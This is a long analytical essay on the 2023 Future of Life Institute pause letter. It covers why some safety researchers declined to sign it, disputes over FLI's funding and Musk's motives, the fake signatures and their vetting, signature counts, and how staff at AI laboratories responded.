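The laboratories were also still listening in July 2026, when their employees published "Pacing the Frontier". thezvi lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its head of safety, Saachi Jain, among the signers. Dean Ball, who had criticised FLI's superintelligence statement the year before, was working at OpenAI and signed too. OpenAI said that the world would need to pace AI development "at some point in the future". The pause letter quoted almost the same words from the company in 2023, so a false alarm does not seem to have changed OpenAI's position much in either direction.

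## Objections to the letter's wording

Some people who would have welcomed a pause did not sign because they could not accept FLI's text. In the LessWrong discussion where Ben Pace decided against signing, one comment, apparently also by Pace, said a six-month pause would be "pretty good if attained". Its writer was willing to sign "a narrower letter" that argued for the pause and dropped much of the rest. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in his roundup on thezvi that he would be thrilled if the pause happened, but he thought the text had serious flaws and did not sign.

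### Propaganda, jobs and extinction

FLI asked whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and whether we should automate away all the jobs, then immediately asked its two questions about existential risk.

Mowshowitz objected that propaganda and lost jobs are fundamentally different problems from humanity losing control of its future, and need very different responses. The case for stopping also depends on the problem, because a government can retrain or compensate people who lose their jobs, but nobody can reverse human extinction.

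Scott Aaronson's questions to the signers show how mixing extinction risk with other harms weakened the letter. He asked whether their reasoning would have applied to basically any new technology, such as the printing press, radio or the Internet. Mowshowitz answered with a firm no for the danger of extinction, but admitted that for the other harms the answer was "kind of, yeah". He also agreed with the economist Adam Ozimek that a pause meant mainly to protect jobs would be a terrible proposal.

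A critic in the LessWrong copy of Stein-Perlman's thread complained that such different concerns "water down" the problem, and that most of them were about deploying models rather than developing them. The second complaint is a good point about propaganda, because people can produce it with models that companies have already released.

Mowshowitz was "very confident" that FLI had mixed the risks on purpose. He thought a training pause was the only readily available step that would lay the groundwork for dealing with either kind. The organisers' concerns were narrower. He noted that Jaan Tallinn clearly supported the letter because of existential risk when he spoke to the BBC, and that Max Tegmark played down the issue of jobs. Greg Colbourn, who wanted a worldwide moratorium, defended the broad appeal in Stein-Perlman's discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argued that a moratorium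 needed the support of a global majority, but that not everyone in that majority had to support it because of existential risk.

The broad wording probably attracted signatures, since many of the early signers whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed cared mostly about present problems. Many of them might not have signed a letter about extinction alone.

But the letter did not win over some of the best-known critics of present-day AI, even though it included their concerns. Mowshowitz called this the worst part of including those concerns, since few of the critics would accept the "peace offering". The linguist Emily Bender attacked FLI for its interest in humanity's distant future. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, said the letter invoked speculative risks and ignored "the version of each problem that's already harming people".

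### "Safe beyond a reasonable doubt"

The commenter, apparently Pace, was scathing about FLI's demand for protocols that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The commenter wrote that no existing audit or protocol could prove this about future AI, and asked whether the authors would "also like the moon on a stick".

An auditor can check whether a laboratory has followed a protocol, but in March 2023 nobody could answer the scientific question of whether following it would ensure the safety of systems much stronger than GPT-4.

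Another LessWrong commenter thought that waiting could never satisfy the standard. He predicted that after six months the supporters would say they were still not convinced and ask for six more, and so on. He thought the only way to find out whether a safety strategy works is to build the technology, which would mean that the pause held back the evidence needed to end it. He pointed out that people learned how much plutonium matters, how pure it must be and how to detect a weapons programme from a distance by building bombs and doing a great deal of research.

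One reply was that FLI wanted to stop only the largest training runs, so researchers could keep experimenting on smaller models. That works if the results carry over to large models. But FLI had justified the pause partly by calling the larger models "unpredictable" and warning of their "emergent capabilities", meaning abilities that appear as models grow. If researchers cannot predict a large model's behavior from smaller ones, FLI's standard for resuming is harder to meet, because tests on small models cannot show beyond a reasonable doubt that a large one is safe.

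One commenter suggested avoiding this problem by restricting what a system could do. The system would keep no memory between tasks and would shut down when an input looked unlike its training data, and other AI systems would review its plans. Developers would then rely less on knowing the system's goals, but they would still have to show that the restrictions worked.

The person who defended experiments on small models agreed that the standard was debatable, but thought it "entirely sane" to pause and use the time to discuss which standard was appropriate. This is a reasonable argument for a pause, but a weaker one for signing a letter that had already chosen a standard.

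Mowshowitz worried that a different sentence, which required confidence that powerful AI will have positive effects, would amount to a near-ban. He thought this would be a heavier burden than American regulators place on drugs or nuclear power. He would instead have asked developers to be "certain" that a new system could be contained and posed no existential risk, and to publish risk assessments before deploying it.

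His version covers fewer harms but requires certainty, whereas FLI's required only confidence. Taken literally, it might have stopped powerful systems just as effectively. He probably did not mean it literally, since elsewhere in the roundup he was willing to resume once there was "acceptably little" existential risk.

### "Unelected tech leaders" and the government

FLI wrote that decisions about jobs, propaganda and control of civilization "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". When Pace reread the letter after a night's sleep, he could not accept this line, among others. He often trusted technology executives' judgement more than that of people in government, and he did not think the problem with executives was that they were unelected. If he had to choose between competent leaders and elected ones, he preferred the competent ones.

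The sentence could be about rights rather than competence, though. Someone can think an executive is wise and still deny that he has the right to risk everybody else's lives. Geoffrey Miller made this kind of argument about the 96% of humanity who are not American, and Pace did not address it. A phrase that put Pace off also expressed the concern of one anonymous signer, who asked Struckman and Kupiec whether society should go on leaving such decisions to "a limited number of tech executives".

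Pace objected more strongly to the sentence saying governments should "step in and institute a moratorium" if the laboratories did not pause quickly. He read it as a threat, and a rather empty one, because FLI could not make governments do anything. If governments did act, he expected officials with vague but considerable power to become corrupt and make things worse, as he thought they had during the Covid pandemic. He argued that under the status quo, people who understood the risks could at least talk to the decision-makers. He said that realistic, concrete stories of how government involvement could go well would change his mind.

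Pace also claimed that "close to literally zero people" in government understood AI systems or the arguments for existential risk. Another commenter disagreed, saying that at least a few important people in the US government had taken a course on the subject. Pace was uncertain but still thought it most likely that no elected official understood the arguments or how a neural network works. Two months later, Ted Lieu, a member of Congress from California, signed a public warning about extinction from AI, according to CryptoCraft's *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*. This suggests that Pace was too pessimistic about who could be persuaded, though it doesn't prove that Lieu understood neural networks.

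Mowshowitz shared much of the distrust. He thought the government powers needed to enforce lasting limits could be nightmarish, but he did not count this against the first six months because "it would not be enforced by government". He wrote that no one was suggesting politicians should enforce this first step. That is wrong, or at least too generous, and Pace read this part of the letter more accurately. FLI did suggest government enforcement, as the fallback if the laboratories refused. Mowshowitz himself saw little chance that they would agree, so on his own forecast the fallback was the part most likely to matter.

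JWS, a supporter on the Effective Altruism Forum, defended the clause. JWS argued that anyone pessimistic about the direction of AI research needs somebody who can coordinate competing companies and gain time, and that the US government is one of the few candidates. JWS did not think that having no letter and no government action would turn out well. JWS also wondered whether the hostility to government on LessWrong reflected a difference between Americans and Britons, but this does not fit Pace, who criticised the electoral systems of both countries.

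Some signers had as little faith in government as Pace did. John Edwards, a retired business professor in Birmingham, told Struckman and Kupiec that governments generally don't understand technology "except as a generator of tax revenues". Phillip Isola, who studies computer vision at MIT, was encouraged by how quickly the Biden administration was moving. "They'll probably mess it up, but it's better than ignoring it," he said. Pace and Isola both expected governments to handle AI badly but disagreed about whether that would be worse than doing nothing, and the letter offered no evidence on that.

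### No case against the next model

The critic who thought the mixture of risks watered down the problem also objected that the letter didn't argue that future systems could be dangerous. Without that argument, the critic thought, the letter seemed alarmist and might waste political capital. Another LessWrong commenter asked why OpenAI should stop training GPT-5 in particular. He complained that FLI had listed bad things an AI could cause "without actually accusing GPT-5 of any of them".

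FLI cited research on AI risk in its footnotes, but most of it concerned advanced AI in general. Showing that the next model would be dangerous also required an argument about how much stronger it would be. Even Mowshowitz was not very worried about GPT-5. He thought it unlikely that AI was already so close to posing an existential threat, and he worried more about what people might attach to such a model than about training it.

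FLI implied that because nobody could understand or predict these systems, developers should have to show that the next one was safe before training it. The letter contained almost no evidence that GPT-5 would be dangerous, so its argument depended on readers agreeing that developers, rather than critics, had the burden of proof.

The letter would have been better if FLI had explained in a sentence or two why it chose the next model. Mowshowitz had little patience with people who demanded that a page and a half cover every consideration, but the reason for this choice was important enough to include.

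The critic later softened this view, writing in an update that it made little sense to read the letter literally. The critic now thought it was better understood as showing that "a range of people" wanted to slow AI down, and that it did "an okay job" of that. The critic still thought the wording could have been much better and that the letter should have included reasons for slowing down.

### What a signature commits a person to

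Pace first objected that signing could trap him, because he would find it awkward to say later that the laboratories' protocols were inadequate. He accepted the reply that FLI had asked for *at least* six months, which left room for an indefinite pause. The letter's standard of safety beyond a reasonable doubt, which he disliked, would also have protected him. If companies announced weak protocols, he could have replied that they did not meet that standard, and nobody could fairly have accused him of going back on his word.

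Pace still did not sign, because the words "at least" did not resolve his objections to the passages about elected leaders and government. He liked other parts, including the call to redirect research towards making systems interpretable and aligned, and thought the letter "pretty well written overall".

A commenter who agreed with Pace argued that people can support a policy without signing a flawed argument for it, and that making sure the usual arguments for a policy are good is one way to support it. Another commenter replied that coordination is hard and time may be short, so an effort "in the ballpark" of what one believes is worth backing.

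Many who did sign took this looser view. Moshe Vardi, who "disagreed with almost every line", told Struckman and Kupiec that the letter was the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was "too important to leave it to the free market". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who also rejected both the request and the reasons, saw that such prominent signatories could give the letter a public impact. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, agreed more closely with the text. "Obviously you don't agree with everything when you sign a document like this," he said. "You weigh it up."

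Rosman's rule is the usual one for petitions, and without something like it a letter of several hundred words would get very few signatures. Vardi applied it very loosely. Someone who saw his name on the list would reasonably have concluded that he wanted laboratories to pause for the reasons FLI gave, but he did not share most of those reasons. That does little harm if he explains himself later, as he did. It does more harm to a safety researcher whose influence depends on people taking their exact words seriously, and Pace was right to worry about it.

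Mowshowitz argued for the looser rule in March 2023, writing that people who sign only when someone has laid out every future detail and they agree with all of it "can't coordinate, and won't". He had declined to sign the letter himself, as he disclosed in 2025. The two positions are compatible, since a person can forgive missing details and still refuse to sign a text he considers wrong. Even so, his advice would have been more persuasive if he had said at the time that he had not signed.

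MaxRa, a commenter in Stein-Perlman's discussion, suggested that people who wanted to reduce the risk could help without signing, by joining the debate the letter had started and proposing something more constructive. Another participant, jackva, was surprised that AI governance experts had no better letter ready, since they must have expected a moment when bolder demands became possible. MaxRa guessed that the experts had not made public campaigning a priority and were unsure what to ask for. MaxRa added that at least a few important topics seemed to depend on one or two extremely busy people.

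FLI could also have asked more safety researchers to comment on a draft. Daniel Eth apparently wanted it to consult the effective altruism community, which included many of them, before going ahead. Mowshowitz replied that a two-month delay would have been harmful and that a draft shared so widely would have leaked. He was probably right about the leak, since even FLI's embargoed text ended up on social media. But FLI could have shown just a few likely objectors the passages on government and protocols.

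### The one-sentence statement of May 2023

Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that avoided nearly all of these objections. Signers only had to agree that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement does not mention jobs or propaganda, set a standard of proof, or call on governments to impose anything.

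*Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) reports that many leading figures who had "sat out" the March letter signed the May letter. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* reports that Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called the May letter a "coming out" for some industry leaders. The table shows what some of the May signatories had done in March.

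| Person | March pause letter | May extinction statement | View of the pause, from other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Signed | Signed | In favour |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Declined | Signed | Would have welcomed it |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Did not sign | Signed | Called a pause unrealistic |
| Sam Altman | Did not sign | Signed | Critical of the letter |
| Demis Hassabis | Did not sign | Signed | Had said DeepMind might one day need to pause |
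| Dario Amodei | Did not sign | Signed | Unclear |

Some people who declined to sign in March signed the Center for AI Safety's statement in May, but this does not show that better wording persuaded them. The May statement left out both the demand for a pause and the wording that people disliked. Someone who wanted a pause but strongly disliked FLI's text would sign it, and so would someone who feared extinction but strongly opposed a pause.

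The same problem would arise with Steven Byrnes, who feared extinction and thought a pause on large training runs would speed up more dangerous research. He could have signed the May statement without contradicting anything he said in March, so his signature would not have shown whether he objected to FLI's wording. The heads of laboratories also had commercial reasons to prefer a statement that placed no demands on their companies.

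Only a person's own explanation can separate the two motives. Mowshowitz gave the clearest one. He said in March that he would be happy to see a pause, but he criticised the mixing of risks and the burden of proof, and he then signed a statement that contained neither. His refusal does seem to have been about the text. One non-signer quoted later on the Effective Altruism Forum had doubts about the request itself, which rewording the letter would not have resolved. He did not think a six-month pause at that moment was the best use of political capital, though he might have viewed a binding agreement among the great powers differently.

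Leaders of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, offered another alternative in an open letter in April 2023. They called for researchers and others to work together on AI's benefits and risks but did not ask for a pause, so signatures on their letter have the same ambiguity. Stein-Perlman added a link to the letter to his post.

According to thezvi, the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 included Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, and Wojciech Zaremba, one of its co-founders. That text was narrower than the March 2023 letter, but it also asked for much less, and three years of progress had given them new reasons to sign.

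Publishing the "narrower letter" from the LessWrong discussion in the same week, with the same six-month pause and little else, would have tested who objected only to the wording. Those people would have signed it, while people who objected to pausing would have refused again. Nobody seems to have circulated such a letter.

FLI's 2025 statement on superintelligence is the nearest substitute, because it was short but still demanded a real restriction. FLI again mentioned economic harm and lost freedoms alongside extinction, but in an introductory paragraph rather than in the demand itself. Mowshowitz signed, so he was evidently willing to support a ban as well as a warning when he could accept the text. However, this ban applied to a kind of AI that did not yet exist, while the pause would have stopped training runs in 2023.

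## Doubts about the sponsor and the signature list

Some people distrusted the pause letter because of who published it, and others because the first list of signatures included people who had never signed. The press covered both doubts widely, but no safety researcher seems to have refused to sign because of either one alone.

### Who paid for FLI

Early news reports often described FLI by its connection to Elon Musk, the letter's most famous signer. Hendrix (2023) called FLI a non-profit "funded and advised by Elon Musk" in *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems*. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* first described the Musk Foundation as FLI's primary donor, then corrected this to "a major donor". Forbes had already repeated the original claim, citing Reuters.

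Calling Musk FLI's "primary" funder was wrong in 2023, though it would have been fair a few years earlier. Musk gave FLI $10 million in 2015, and Fortune (2015) reported in July that FLI was awarding $7 million of it as research grants. FLI's tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, show about $13.5 million in total contributions from 2014 to 2020. If all of Musk's money passed through FLI's accounts, he provided roughly three-quarters of its donations in those years.

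In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, made a far larger gift. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, values it at $665.8 million. Fortune (2022) reported that the Musk Foundation had sent FLI $4 million, apparently in the same year. These two gifts account for nearly all the contributions in FLI's 2021 filing.

| Period | Contributions FLI reported | Musk's known gifts | Musk's share |
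|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 to 2020 | $13.5 million | $10 million | about 74% |
| 2021 | $670.5 million | $4 million | 0.6% |
| 2022 | $21,898 | none | none |
| Whole period | $684 million | $14 million | about 2% |

Buterin gave cryptocurrency, which sold for less than its value on paper. FLI reported losing about $214 million on sales of assets in 2021 and 2022. Even with that entire loss subtracted, his gift was worth more than 30 times Musk's known donations. In 2022, the last full year before the letter, FLI received less than $22,000 in total donations, so it was not relying on new money from Musk when its staff wrote the letter.

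The Future of Life Institute's current funding page, *Finances*, calls Buterin "our largest donor by far" and says he has no role in FLI's decisions. FLI also says it takes no money from companies trying to build human-level AI, and names Musk's SpaceXAI as an example. That rule covers companies, so it would not necessarily stop Musk from donating personally.

Jaan Tallinn has much more obvious influence over the Future of Life Institute (FLI) than Musk does, because he is a past donor and one of its five directors. An earlier version of FLI's *Finances* named him as the one exception to its rule that donors do not influence its positions. Tallinn also had money in Anthropic, which could have used a pause to catch up with OpenAI. Anyone looking for a financial motive had at least as much reason to ask about Tallinn as about Musk, although Tallinn later publicly complained that Anthropic had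 not signed.

### Did Musk want to slow down a rival?

Musk co-founded OpenAI. Semafor reported that he proposed taking it over in 2018, and that when Sam Altman and the board refused, he left and went back on a large planned donation. Forbes used this history to argue that Musk was far behind in AI and had tried to "launder his concern about OpenAI" through FLI.

Will Aldred quoted the Forbes article in the discussion that Stein-Perlman started, and in mid-April he added news that made it look more plausible. Musk had incorporated an AI company called X.AI in Nevada on 9 March, five days before OpenAI released GPT-4 and 13 days before the date on the letter. He had also bought thousands of Nvidia processors and begun recruiting engineers from DeepMind and other laboratories.

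A pause would have suited such a company, since the letter's limit did not affect anyone still working towards GPT-4's level. Fortune (2023) reported in July that Musk said he started the company, by then called xAI, to "understand the universe" and prevent human extinction.

Max Tegmark, FLI's president, told Reuters that the suspicion was "quite hilarious", that Musk had no role in drafting the letter, and that it was "not about one company". FLI's FAQ also doesn't mention Musk in its account of the drafting. Both accounts come from FLI, but nobody seems to have produced evidence against them.

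Musk's motives were probably mixed. He was funding AI safety research in early 2015, months before OpenAI existed, so he did not invent his concern to hurt the company. But he signed a letter asking others to pause while he was preparing to compete with them, and its readers had no way of knowing that. This is a good reason to ignore his signature but not the letter itself, since Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell advised on the text and had no known stake in Musk's company.

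Safety researchers who explained why they declined did not mention Musk. The news about X.AI also came about two weeks after most of them had decided. Aldred took the rivalry theory seriously enough to post it, but he thought it explained perhaps 20% of why the letter existed, with wide uncertainty. He had signed anyway and thought the letter did more good than harm.

Tristan Williams, a sympathetic commenter, started the main discussion of whether Musk was a reason to stay away from the letter. He had expected a hostile reaction because the effective altruists he knew looked down on Musk, partly for co-founding OpenAI. He asked whether a movement that wanted to distance itself from "potentially fraught figures" should avoid endorsing the letter, though he did not think Musk was quite that bad. Greg Colbourn replied that with enough signers, everyone would find a few they admired. Williams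 doubted it. He thought people had become more likely to avoid anything involving someone they disliked, citing users who left Twitter because of Musk.

Zvi Mowshowitz was less patient with this kind of objection. In his roundup on thezvi, he listed personal attacks among the weak arguments against the letter and wrote that what mattered was "whether the ideas are right, not who is saying what".

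### The researchers FLI cited

FLI opened the letter by claiming that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research". The footnote to this sentence cites 12 works. Four of the cited researchers objected within days.

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the first work on the list. The paper criticised the rush to ever-larger language models, so it is easy to see why FLI thought it helped the case for a pause. Bender disagreed, writing in tweets quoted by Vice that the harms "have never been about 'too powerful AI'". She and her co-authors worried about people using language models to concentrate power and reproduce oppression, and about damage to the information people rely on and to the natural environment.

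Gebru thought it ironic that FLI wanted to pause anything stronger than GPT-4 but left out so many of GPT-4's own problems. She mentioned badly paid African workers left with post-traumatic stress, and "massive data theft". Mitchell, by then at the AI company Hugging Face, told Reuters that the letter promoted "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI".

Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut had co-written a paper arguing that existing AI could make existential threats worse, for example by influencing decisions about nuclear war or climate change. She shared FLI's interest in human survival but objected that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks". She also found it "pretty rich" that Musk had signed a letter warning about propaganda, given reports that misinformation had risen on Twitter since he bought it. Twitter was about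 to start charging for research data, and she said this had already affected her laboratory's work on misinformation.

Tegmark answered that citing someone "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence". This does not answer Bender's objection, which was to that sentence. It said that research had shown risks from human-competitive AI, and she said her research was about something else. FLI could have avoided the dispute by citing her paper for a separate sentence about harms from existing models.

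Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, was happier to be cited in the letter's footnotes. He stood by the letter's contents and told Reuters that it was sensible to consider unlikely events with devastating consequences. So he agreed with at least the letter's main idea in March 2023, though this does not show that he signed it.

Several critics also objected to FLI's supposed longtermism, its concern for humanity's distant future. Vice said FLI hosted some of the biggest proponents of this view. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, called the letter "essentially misdirection" and wanted laws on where and when people could use language models. Arvind Narayanan accepted that FLI had raised "valid long-term concerns" but said people had repeatedly used such concerns to divert attention from present harms. He also feared that exaggerating the danger would lead companies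 to lock their models down, which would make security problems harder to fix.

The Future of Life Institute replied in its FAQ that work on present harms and work on future harms were "not mutually exclusive". It cited its support for the European Union's AI Act and for American action against misleading claims about AI.

The longtermist label does not fit the letter very well. Someone who cares only about people alive today still has reason to fear extinction if it might happen in the next few decades, and many signers expected powerful AI sooner than that. The objection that concern about extinction draws attention away from present harms is stronger, because reporters and legislators can only deal with so many problems at once. But neither the critics nor FLI showed whether this concern had reduced work on present harms.

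This protest mostly came from people who were never likely to sign. It could still have made safety researchers more cautious, since a signer might face a public fight with well-known critics. Williams worried that the letter would encourage people to see the AI safety field as "selfish elitists", but he was still inclined to support it.

### The Swedish grant and the lack of consultation

In January 2023, two months before the letter, the Swedish magazine Expo reported on FLI's dealings over a proposed grant to the Nya Dagbladet Foundation, which Expo called pro-Nazi, and put Musk's name in the headline. FLI said that it had permanently rejected the project and paid nothing, and that Musk played no part in its grant decisions. It also disputed the description of the foundation, noting that the previous Swedish government had certified it as charitable and given about $30,000 to *Nya Dagbladet*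 in 2021.

None of the known decliners seems to have given this as a reason, and it did not become a major theme in the arguments about the letter. Someone who already disliked FLI might well have remembered it two months later, though.

FLI had consulted a few experts and heads of non-profits but left out much of the small field whose members it then asked to sign, and researchers complained about this. Daniel Eth criticized FLI's conduct but did not seem to oppose the petition itself.

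A critic on LessWrong called it a failure that FLI did not seem to have involved OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta and Google, even though the letter could succeed only if they stopped training. FLI had a reasonable motive for not involving them, because companies asked to approve a demand on themselves would probably have weakened or delayed it. But asking OpenAI one question might have prevented the early draft's false claim that the company was already training GPT-5.

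### How false names got onto the list

People signed through a form on FLI's website. In the first days, names appeared publicly without needing FLI's approval. Pranksters soon added false ones, which staff deleted when they noticed them.

Brandon Gorrell reported in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that Sam Altman and Bill Gates were near the top of the list before the press embargo ended. Altman's name made it look as if the head of OpenAI was asking his own company to stop. Anthony Aguirre, an FLI officer, told Gorrell that both signatures were fake and that FLI had removed them and "tightened our vetting process". Altman's name then appeared again, along with the rapper Ja Rule's.

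Someone also added a false entry for Xi Jinping, which listed several of his decorations and misspelled "People's Republic of China". The false entry for Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was more believable and probably did more harm. LeCun is one of the best-known sceptics of existential risk, so his signature would have been big news. He denied on Twitter that he had signed.

FLI blamed the broken embargo. According to its FAQ, people "incorrectly and maliciously" added names before FLI was ready to publish widely. A commenter called Larks had already guessed this under Stein-Perlman's post.

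The embargo explains why FLI was unprepared, but not why the form published names without approval. If FLI had checked each name before publishing it, the public would never have seen the silly submissions that followed the early leak. The embargo also can't explain why Altman's name reappeared after it had ended and FLI had promised better checks.

### What FLI did about it

FLI added an email check to the form. This would have stopped the simplest pranks, but it confirms only that the signer has access to an email account, not that the account belongs to the person named.

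FLI also stopped displaying new names while it continued to collect them. In a notice above the list, FLI said that this would let its "vetting processes" catch up, and that it had directly verified all the signatures near the top. FLI apparently made a broader claim to Vice, which reported that the institute had verified all signatories "through direct communication". The notice is easier to believe, because FLI would not have needed to catch up if it had already contacted everyone.

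Gorrell wrote that Krystal Hu of Reuters had confirmed the signatures of Musk and Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI. Tegmark personally vouched for the signatures of Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

FLI could have used a simpler method from the start, reading each name before adding it. One LessWrong commenter, apparently Ben Pace, had done this with a colleague when he helped run an earlier petition supporting the blogger Scott Alexander. They usually went through the names in batches every hour or two and asked others about any they doubted. He thought checking some emails would delay FLI's high-profile signatures by 6 to 48 hours but keep people's trust, and he offered to help.

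This would have been practical for the early signatures. At a minute per name, the first 1,100 would have taken about 18 hours, which a few volunteers could have finished in a day. It would have been much harder for the more than 30,000 people who eventually signed.

The five known false names (Altman, Gates, Xi, LeCun and Ja Rule) were a tiny part of the list, which had some 1,800 names at the end of the first week. But people noticed those five because they were famous, and a false entry for an obscure professor could have stayed up for years. The Future of Life Institute still gives an address on the letter's page for anyone who thinks it listed them by mistake.

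The false names mattered more than their number suggests because many signers saw the letter mainly as a way to show that respected people were worried about AI, which works only if readers believe the names. The list itself quickly became news. Within a few days of the letter's release, Asia Business Daily, drawing on the Guardian's reporting, ran an article headlined *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*.

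### How many people signed

Reported signature totals vary widely, mostly because they were counted at different times. Jeremy Kahn's report for Fortune (2023) gave over 1,100 on 29 March. Global Relay's *Musk and global tech experts urge pause in AI development* gave more than 1,400 within a day of publication. A year later, FLI's Aguirre (2024) reported more than 30,000 in *The Pause Letter*.

| Date | Number | Source |
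|---|---|---|
| 29 March 2023 | over 1,100 | Fortune |
| Within a day of publication | over 1,400 | Global Relay |
| 31 March 2023 | over 1,800 | Reuters |
| March 2024 | over 30,000 | Aguirre |
| August 2026 | 31,810 | Future of Life Institute |

The early figures probably count the names FLI had published. FLI was holding back new names, so the number of people who had filled in the form by the end of March was almost certainly higher. Vice's story about the first week begins with "more than 30,000" signers, which does not match the other counts. The writer may have included signatures that FLI had not yet processed, or an editor may have updated the number later.

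The number 1,800 adds to the confusion because FLI's FAQ uses it for chief executives, saying that over 1,800 of them and over 1,500 professors had signed. Together that is far more than the total Reuters gave on the day FLI first posted the FAQ. FLI kept updating the page, so it probably added these figures later.

A total of 50,000 has also circulated, but neither the letter's page nor Aguirre's anniversary article supports it. That total might have included unchecked submissions, or people may be confusing the letter with FLI's 2025 statement on superintelligence, which did pass 50,000. The best current figure for the pause letter is 31,810. It is better read as a count of accepted signatures than of verified ones, since FLI has claimed to have directly verified only the names at the top.

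### Later letters

The Center for AI Safety's extinction statement of May 2023 does not seem to have caused a similar scandal, though little is on record about how the center checked its names. The names were easier to check in one respect, because the best-known signers ran large companies or held senior academic posts, and reporters could quickly ask them or their employers. Altman, whose name pranksters had twice put on the March letter, did sign the May statement and was at the top of the list, according to Fortune.

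FLI has continued to collect very large numbers of signatures, with 134,015 on its counter for the superintelligence statement. Checking those by hand at a minute each would take one person more than a year of full-time work, so the prominent names are again more trustworthy than the total. For its *Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026, FLI hides the count.

### Did anyone refuse because of the list?

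Nobody is on record as refusing to sign only because of the false names. People who complained about them generally had other objections or supported the letter anyway.

The LessWrong critic who called the lack of verification "a pretty big mistake" also thought the letter was alarmist and mixed up different problems. Another commenter found it "especially egregious" that FLI had accepted names without checking them, but mainly feared the letter would antagonise researchers working on more powerful AI. JWS, a supporter in Stein-Perlman's discussion, singled out the unverified signatures as a concern but still backed the letter on balance. Mowshowitz thought poor execution was a bad reason to oppose the letter.

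Pace is the most informative case. If he wrote the comment about the earlier petition, he understood the problem better than almost anyone and offered to help FLI fix it. But when he explained why he was not signing, he talked about safety protocols and governments and did not mention the signature list.

Some people may have declined to sign without saying so. Several people who worked in AI told Gorrell privately that they were "shocked" by some of the names and "didn't trust any of it" because the list was so hard to vet. He does not say whether any of them would otherwise have signed. Someone who objected only to the false names could have waited a few days for FLI to improve its checks and signed then.

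## Employment at AI laboratories

Researchers at a frontier laboratory who signed the pause letter were publicly asking their own employer to stop its most ambitious work. At least three people at DeepMind signed. No one then working at OpenAI or Anthropic is known to have signed, but in July 2026 more than 850 people at those two companies signed a different letter about slowing AI down. An employer can affect whether staff sign in several ways besides fear, so the lack of known signatures in 2023 does not show that staff were afraid.

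### What would count as evidence

A researcher at an AI laboratory may not have signed because their employer forbade it, because they feared the consequences, or because they disagreed with the letter. Distinguishing these reasons requires more specific evidence than a missing name.

| Explanation | What would show it |
|---|---|
| A ban on signing | A written rule, or staff who say managers told them not to sign |
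| Fear of consequences | Staff who wanted to sign but held back, or who would sign only anonymously |
| Loyalty | Staff who expect no punishment but will not criticise the company while they work there |
| Financial interest | More signatures from companies that a pause would help than from the one it would hurt most |
| Belief that safety work belongs in a leading laboratory | The same opinion in writing before the letter, or from people with no stake in the company |

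Beliefs also affect who works at AI laboratories. People who think nobody should train larger models are unlikely to apply to a company that trains them, so a laboratory could have no signers even if nobody pressured its staff.

### DeepMind's signers

The Future of Life Institute's PDF of May 2023 names about 110 prominent signers, three of whom gave DeepMind as their employer: Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar. That confirms Kenton and Kumar, whose signatures would otherwise rest on unofficial copies of the list. (The same PDF names Andrew Critch, Steve Omohundro and Roman Yampolskiy, so they were signers too. Critch is missing from the early copy.)

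If Google had a rule against signing, it did not stop Krakovna, Kenton and Kumar, who signed openly. Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* mentioned "engineers working for DeepMind" when the letter had only 1,125 signatures. Krakovna co-founded FLI, so her signature is unlikely to have surprised her managers. The PDF gives no connection to FLI for Kenton or Kumar.

Signing does not seem to have ruined anyone's career at Google. Krakovna and Kenton both still worked there in July 2026, according to *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of a later signer list. Kenton had moved from senior research scientist in 2023 to staff research scientist and was leading a team on AI oversight. Nobody deciding in March 2023 could have known this, and a junior researcher might reasonably have felt less secure than Krakovna.

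A simple account based on financial interest can't explain the whole pattern of signatures. The letter's limit would have held back OpenAI first, so staff at Google and Anthropic had less to lose from a pause and perhaps something to gain. That fits the three signatures from DeepMind, but not the lack of known signers at Anthropic, which was also behind OpenAI.

### What the leaders said in 2023

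Anthropic was the only main laboratory to comment for Kahn's 29 March article. Its spokesperson said it was "helpful that people are beginning to debate different approaches" to making AI safer, and referred him to an existing Anthropic blog post on AI safety. The spokesperson neither supported nor opposed a pause. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented.

The blog post was probably *Core Views on AI Safety*, which Anthropic had published about three weeks earlier. In it, the company explained that it existed largely because it thought safety researchers needed to work on the most capable models. Because the post predates the letter, Anthropic cannot have invented this argument to excuse its staff for not signing, although the argument would be convenient at any time for a company that sells such models.

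Sam Altman responded in mid-April, at the MIT event where he called part of the letter "sort of silly". He agreed that laboratories should be careful and become more rigorous about safety, but said the letter lacked most of the technical nuance about where a pause was needed. This criticism was fair, since the letter never defined "more powerful", but he does not seem to have proposed a definition himself.

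Altman's assurance that OpenAI would not train GPT-5 for some time makes his refusal harder to understand. If OpenAI had no larger training run planned for the next six months, promising not to start one would have changed its plans very little. He may have worried about the precedent, or about who would decide when OpenAI could resume.

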